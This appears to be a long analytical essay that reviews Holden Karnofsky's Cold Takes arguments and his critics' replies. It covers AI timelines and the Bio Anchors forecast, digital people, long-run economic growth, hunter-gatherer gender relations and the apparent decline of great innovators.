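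In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that once developers can afford an expensive route to transformative AI, they will take it or find a cheaper one, so the date when they can afford it is a "soft upper bound". Yudkowsky doubted that the expensive route would work, and suspected that a scaled-up version of the language model GPT-3 would soon stop improving. Karnofsky thought something not too far from that design was a strong contender. In response to Platt's Law, he said that his own median forecast was 40 years away and that he knew several people who had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less.

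One commenter said Karnofsky had missed the main point, which was that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence along different paths. Karnofsky answered that the comparison with evolution was a minor part of the method, used mainly as an upper limit. Another commenter said the burden of proof is reversed when deciding what to do, because people who assume they have decades may be unprepared. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acted as though there were only 10 to 15 years, much less than his median estimate.

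Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews how the forecast has fared. Cotra roughly foresaw the growth in spending and the fall in prices. Her large mistake was to expect algorithms to improve 30% a year, when they improved about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, a fairly easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest gains. She had also assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be even slower. She had acknowledged that this was the part of the forecast she had researched least.

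Effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithmic efficiency, therefore grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. According to the article, it had to grow by a factor of about a trillion, or twelve orders of magnitude. That would take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the faster one. In 2023 Tom Davidson had published an updated model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development and gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into the model, it gave 2030.

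A median of 2030 implies a chance of more than 50% by 2036, which exceeds Karnofsky's upper limit. That limit now looks too low, though nobody can be certain before 2036, and even then a single outcome would not settle the question. His lower limit has held up better. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now in the middle of the debate, and Karnofsky had said that the model understated the case for 2036, because profitable AI might attract investment that sped up progress further.

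The upper limit also had a problem that did not depend on Cotra's numbers. Showing that developers could afford a brute-force route by 2060 is a reason to expect AI by about then, but not a reason to doubt that they will find a cheaper route sooner. Karnofsky more or less said this to Yudkowsky when he told him that Bio Anchors gave no positive reason to abandon short timelines held on other grounds. His case against short timelines rested mostly on the burden of proof and a lack of strong arguments for them. That may justify making a cautious estimate oneself, but it is a weak reason to have little sympathy with anyone whose estimate is above 50%.

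Yudkowsky was closer on the dates, though his reasons were partly mistaken. By early 2026 the new approach he expected had not replaced deep learning, and bigger models had kept improving fairly predictably, according to the same article. Karnofsky's argument was the stronger one on that question.

### Digital people

The earliest reply, *Digital People FAQ*, addresses the philosophical question of whether a simulated person would be conscious. Karnofsky believed that a sufficiently detailed and accurate simulation would be, for the same reasons that people are. He asked readers to imagine replacing the neurons in his brain one at a time with electronic devices that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. His behaviour would not change, and he could not notice his experience fading, because noticing might lead him to remark on it, which would change his behaviour. Once every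 neuron had been replaced, one could move the whole network onto a computer.

He also imagined talking to a digital copy of himself. The copy would insist that it was conscious, having reached this view from the same facts and by the same reasoning as Karnofsky. He saw no rational basis for telling the copy it was wrong.

In *Digital people*, Robert Long traces the first argument to the philosopher David Chalmers and doubts that the replacement is possible. He cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's point that neurons are living cells that do much more than pass on signals. Small molecules diffuse through them, and blood flow and gene regulation affect what they do. An electronic part that did all of this would be very hard to make, and one that did less would change the person's behaviour, so the thought experiment could not proceed as Karnofsky described.

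Long thinks the argument from the copy is stronger. A computer could in principle simulate the cells, molecules and blood flow too, and Godfrey-Smith accepts this. The argument still depends on Karnofsky's assumption that people believe they are conscious because of the way their brains process information, whatever the brains are made of. Someone who rejects that assumption will say the copy insists it is conscious only because it reproduces what the original person would say. Karnofsky expected most philosophers who think the mind is physical to agree with him, and cited a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers held that view of the mind. He relied on his own impression of the field for the claim that they would agree about simulations.

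Long also asked why anyone would build many digital people. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to come first and make them possible, but that AI could presumably do most jobs more cheaply than a simulation of a whole brain with all its biology, and it might not be conscious. Karnofsky had allowed for something similar in a footnote to the FAQ, where he imagined very capable AI systems without consciousness alongside conscious digital beings with few skills.

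Karnofsky thought that if digital people could not be conscious, the stakes would be lower but still high, because digital people would be numerous and productive enough to decide how biological humans lived. This answer assumes that many digital people would exist, so it is a weaker reply to Long's doubt about whether anyone would build them in large numbers. That doubt matters less for lock-in, since the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could run on AI systems alone.

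## How did he answer objections to his claims about growth and history?

Karnofsky drew heavily on economic history to make an AI-driven explosion in growth sound less strange. He argued that growth has been speeding up for thousands of years and cannot stay at today's rate for thousands more. He also wrote about whether growth had made life better and whether people had become worse at producing great art and science. Critics objected to his claims on all these subjects.

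### Has growth been speeding up all along?

Karnofsky attributed the acceleration to his feedback loop of ideas, output and people. *Modeling the human trajectory*, by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), fitted a curve to estimates of past output. The curve reaches infinity this century when extended forward. Karnofsky took this to mean that the economy would grow as fast as possible until it hit its limits.

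A simplified version shows how a curve can reach infinity by a fixed date. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into 2,000 years.

Ben Garfinkel had disputed the history behind this the year before Cold Takes began, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He looked for evidence that growth rates rose in this way from the start of farming until the 20th century, and found very little. The economist Michael Kremer had made the claim in a classic 1993 paper. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Most of the other estimates Garfinkel examined did not clearly show the pattern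 either, and the best-grounded ones were slightly at odds with it. He also thought Kremer's model probably overstated innovation's role in growth before industrialization.

Garfinkel accepted that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he thought a one-off change fitted the evidence at least as well as a trend going back millennia, which left less reason to expect another explosion in growth.

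A long comment under his post defended continuous acceleration. The commenter agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too unreliable to use, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 could distort the comparison with earlier growth. But the commenter argued that growth has clearly kept accelerating since 1500, when the data improve, and that a history with three separate phases has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. This is a good argument about the last 500 years, but it barely addresses the ten thousand years before them, which acceleration would have to cover to be a long trend.

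Karnofsky responded to the debate in the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*. His best guess was that the data fitted acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously, and he was far from confident. He therefore asked what would happen to his argument if better data ruled out acceleration. The main alternative was growth modes, the view that economic history has a few distinct phases, each with its own growth rate. On that view, growth was extremely slow before farming, somewhat faster after it, and far faster in the last 200 years. This leaves open whether an even faster mode could come next.

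Robin Hanson estimated in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. His preferred model gave 6.3 years for industry. The actual figure was about 15, which he attributed to the economy still being in the middle of a slow transition. By the model's figures, each mode was roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

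In a later version that Karnofsky quoted, Hanson also considered a much slower new mode, with a doubling time of two years. Even if it lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would be over in 40 years. Karnofsky concluded that the growth-modes view, like the view that growth accelerates continuously, pointed to a dramatic speed-up this century and to the economy reaching its limits not long afterwards.

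Karnofsky considered Hanson's extrapolation less straightforward than Roodman's, because Roodman extended a single curve, whereas Hanson had to assume that the growth modes follow a pattern. Karnofsky saw no very strong reason to expect a pattern in when the modes begin or how fast growth is in each, but he thought Hanson's projection was a reasonable best guess if there is one.

There is very little history from which to establish such a pattern. Hanson had only two transitions between economic modes, and he got a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. His preferred model also did badly on timing. If industry had lasted through as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. In another version of the abstract, Hanson wrote that the history only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

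Karnofsky does not mention in his note that Garfinkel's doubts about the data also apply to Hanson's growth modes. For most of the farming era, Hanson relied on the same population estimates as Kremer. The doubts probably weaken Hanson's argument less than Kremer's, because Hanson needs only a rough growth rate for each phase. If farming economies doubled every 2,000 years instead of every 909, his method would still give a next doubling time of about one to three weeks.

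Karnofsky also used history to answer people who argued that growth had always been constant and that predicting transformative AI therefore required exceptionally strong evidence. Both accounts of the past support his answer, since growth has changed enormously in each. He admitted that the case would be a bit weaker if it had to rely on the growth-modes account.

He had another argument that does not depend on ancient population figures. As Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour, because more capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital. Most of these models assume full automation of both research and production, whereas Karnofsky thought automating research alone would be enough. If Garfinkel is right, the case must depend more on full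 automation, the point that already worried Karnofsky most.

### Can today's growth continue for 10,000 years?

Karnofsky argued in *This Can't Go On* that even today's growth rate is temporary. He assumed growth of 2% a year, which doubles the economy about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size (1.02⁸²⁰⁰).

The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Karnofsky's high-end estimate was 5.4 × 10⁶⁹, which treated all the galaxy's mass as hydrogen, the lightest atom. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without going far faster than light, so each available atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He adapted this calculation from Hanson's blog and cited another calculation suggesting that energy would run out sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the output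 of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

Some readers thought it was obvious that growth must slow long before then. Others asked why growth should need ever more matter when creativity might keep improving the quality of life without it. Karnofsky answered the second group in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, published on 27 August 2021.

Karnofsky agreed that the economy could conceivably grow to several times the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Suppose someone discovers an experience that the market values at 10⁸⁵ of today's dollars. The world produces a little under 10¹⁴ dollars of goods and services a year, so this one experience would be worth about 10⁷¹ times as much. If one person bought it, the economy would reach that size, even though the person having the experience would be made of only about 10²⁸ atoms.

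Karnofsky then tried to convey how good the experience would have to be. Someone who was indifferent to risk, and valued their own life at about a year of world output, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took this gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that they would all lose. He acknowledged that the assumption about risk was "iffy", since people might pay vast sums for an experience but refuse to stake their lives on it at those odds.

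In his second illustration, Karnofsky supposed, implausibly, that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagined a "perfect year" in which every second was that good, and a galaxy with a person having such a year in place of every atom. By his calculation, 2% annual growth would produce an economy worth that much in 9,150 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those people would need to end up with a year about 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

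Karnofsky's calculation mistakenly gives a year 3 × 10⁸ seconds instead of about 3 × 10⁷, which makes his perfect year ten times too valuable. At 2% growth, the economy becomes ten times larger in about 116 years, so correcting the mistake moves the date that much earlier, to a little over 9,000 years from now, and slightly helps his argument.

By the same arithmetic, disputes about the exact limit make little difference. If each atom could support a billion times today's world economy, growth could continue for only about another 1,050 years. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to argue that there is no limit or that it is almost unimaginably high.

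Karnofsky's illustrations show that such growth would require a transformed world where beings get far more out of life than any human ever has. He thought that anyone who learned how to build such a world would probably rearrange the available matter quickly and soon approach the limits. It would be odd for them to improve things by a steady 2% a year for thousands of years.

He conceded that the argument was "never meant to be a mathematical proof" and that such growth remained possible in theory. But he asked why anyone should expect it, given that the trend is only a couple of hundred years old. He suggested that growth might instead accelerate, as he believed it had over the longer term, or gradually slow down. Only the first alternative relies on the history that Garfinkel disputed, so the argument does not depend on Garfinkel being wrong.

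It also proves less about the present century than the title suggests. Growth at today's rate could continue for another 82 centuries before reaching Karnofsky's limit, so he claimed only that this was likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. Making it the fastest would take something like advanced AI. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answered readers who wondered why they should care about such a distant limit. He said he tried to think like an observer billions of years old, for whom the current growth rate has only just begun.

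### How equal were men and women before farming?

Karnofsky's interest in growth led him to ask whether life had improved over the very long run, including the hundreds of thousands of years before farming. *Pre-agriculture gender relations seem bad* (19 October 2021) challenged the popular idea that hunter-gatherers treated men and women as equals.

His main source was a 1986 paper by Hayden, Deal, Cannon and Casey. It scores 33 non-agricultural societies that anthropologists observed in modern times on 13 properties, such as whether women could become leaders. Karnofsky counted 25 societies with no apparent possibility of female leaders and 19 where women had little or no say in the band's affairs. Only six fit neither description, and four of those had other restrictions, such as taboos on women hunting. That left two reasonable candidates for equality, the Mara and the Agta.

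He also checked the sources behind Wikipedia's claim that nearly all African hunter-gatherers are egalitarian. One was a study of ancient remains in the Americas, where 11 of 27 people apparently buried with big-game hunting tools seemed to be women. Another quoted an anthropologist who had written that an Mbuti woman was in no way a man's social inferior, but who also reported that the Mbuti considered "a certain amount of wife-beating" good. Karnofsky was right that these sources did not support such a broad claim. But his own conclusion about prehistory depends on how closely modern hunter-gatherers resemble ancient ones, and he said only that modern groups were the best evidence available.

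The anthropologist Will Buckner criticised the post on Twitter on 29 November. He liked the 1986 paper, but had spent about two years on a similar project and found that scoring societies this way took a lot of subjective judgement. He pointed out that women lead women's spaces and initiations in many hunter-gatherer societies. Among the Andaman Islanders, the specialist who scars both boys and girls at initiation and chooses the design is a woman. Buckner leaned towards calling this a leadership role, though the paper apparently had not. He concluded that people have to read the original accounts and "can't just accept codes".

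Karnofsky replied in the Cold Takes post *Replies to Ancient Tweets* that he was "spiritually very on board" with this. He thought he had looked at a couple of the original accounts, but many were in expensive, out-of-print books, and checking everything could have taken weeks. He had gone further than any other short treatment he could find, so he published what he had and hoped someone would point out what he had missed. He argued that publishing in this way was a better general rule than investigating every question fully.

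He conceded very little about the conclusion. He thought leading women's spaces was not good enough, and he would not instinctively call the Andaman specialist a leader in the sense of having political power over the whole society, though he guessed that the details mattered. He did not think these corrections changed the picture much if they were the biggest anyone had.

That seems right about Buckner's two examples, but his criticism applies beyond them. Karnofsky had said he trusted specific findings, such as the absence of female leaders among the Mbuti, more than an anthropologist's broad statement that women were equal. But a score in a table, though it looks specific, also depends on someone's judgement about what counts as a leader. Neither of them worked out how many of the 25 societies would change category under a looser definition, so the exchange does not show how far Karnofsky's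 count depends on the definition.

Later research supports part of his picture. In *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real*, Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues argue that men hunt more often than women, although there are well-studied cases of women hunting, and that every known contemporary hunter-gatherer society divides labour by gender. They were replying to Anderson and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that women hunt in 79% of foraging societies. A gendered division of labour does not settle who held power, because men and women can do different work without one group ruling the other.

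Karnofsky did not claim that hunter-gatherers were worse off in every way. The overview in Cold Takes' *Was life better in hunter gatherer times* lists their mental health, their treatment of children and how they rated their own well-being as unknown. By August 2025 he was saying on the Clearer Thinking podcast that farming itself may have made life worse, with more violence and perhaps poorer nutrition, according to an online summary of the episode, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025).

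### Where is today's Beethoven?

In *Where's Today's Beethoven?* (4 January 2022), Karnofsky asked why nobody had surpassed Beethoven in about 200 years, even though far more people now have the education and health to become great musicians. He asked the same about Darwin and Shakespeare. He argued that the most acclaimed figures in both art and science come disproportionately from the past, after adjusting for growth in population and education.

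Karnofsky counted acclaimed figures from 1400 to 1950 and found that their number had risen. Relative to total population, it was fairly steady in art and rose in science. A clear decline appeared only when he divided by an "effective population", his estimate of how many people had a realistic chance of producing top work. He based this estimate on factors such as literacy, urbanisation, poverty and university degrees, and said the effective population was very hard to measure.

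Karnofsky considered three explanations: past societies may have been better at producing innovation, critics may be biased towards old work, or people may find the easiest ideas first and need more and more effort to find the rest. He preferred the third, "innovation as mining", which is close to the Jones growth model he had explained the previous September. For technology, he had separate evidence from economists that the number of researchers in the United States had risen sharply while productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

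Readers offered many other explanations, which Karnofsky answered on 25 January in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*. Several thought he had underestimated the critics' bias. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, pointed to two Rolling Stone lists of the 500 best songs, from 2004 and 2021. Both placed the peak of music decades in the past, but the peak was about seven years later in the 2021 list. It should not have moved if music had peaked at a certain date, and it might have moved by the full 17 years if critics were purely nostalgic for their youth, so the shift suggests some nostalgia. But Clancy noted that the films in Sight and Sound magazine's top ten still dated from around 1945 on average.

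Another reader, Jeff Sackmann, argued that Beethoven seems unmatched partly because so much later classical music imitates him. Karnofsky suspected that critics also copy each other, so an early reputation can last for a very long time. He had hinted at this in his first post, where he noted that well-known rankings of baseball and basketball players also favour the past, although he had little doubt that play had improved.

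Others said that critics cannot keep up. In one reader's example, intellectuals once read 50 of the 100 serious books published in a year, but now read only 500 of 10,000. Karnofsky thought this was probably a big part of the answer. But he argued that if there are 100 times as many musicians, the very best should be better than before and win more acclaim, and his data did not show that. He was assuming that critics find the best work, which the reader doubted. Still, critics in the example read ten times as many books as before, so the best of those books should be better.

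Ben Todd suggested that perhaps 1 person in 10 million is a top innovator, regardless of how many people go to school or live in cities. If so, the "effective population" adjustment would be unnecessary, and most of the decline before 1950 would disappear. Karnofsky found this hard to believe, because nutrition and exposure to other innovators ought to matter and because great work had often come from a few places. His doubt is reasonable, but he offered no measurement to support it.

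Karnofsky changed his mind mainly about art. He said he had understated the critics' bias, partly because he felt awkward saying that Beethoven's reputation might rest on "silly reasons". Listening repeatedly to the Beach Boys' *Pet Sounds*, the top-rated album in one of his datasets, had also made him more inclined to think the critics were biased. He now thought that people who could ignore reputation might find no stagnation in art, and therefore no need for more artists. He still thought that growth in science would fall without more innovators.

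He seems to have kept that view. According to the August 2025 summary, he said that output per researcher had declined because the easiest ideas were found early, and suggested that AI could make up for this by adding many more minds. The burst of AI proofs in mathematics in 2026 fits this idea, since it came from a huge increase in the effort applied to old problems. It does not show why human researchers had slowed down, because that much extra effort could have produced many results whichever explanation was correct.
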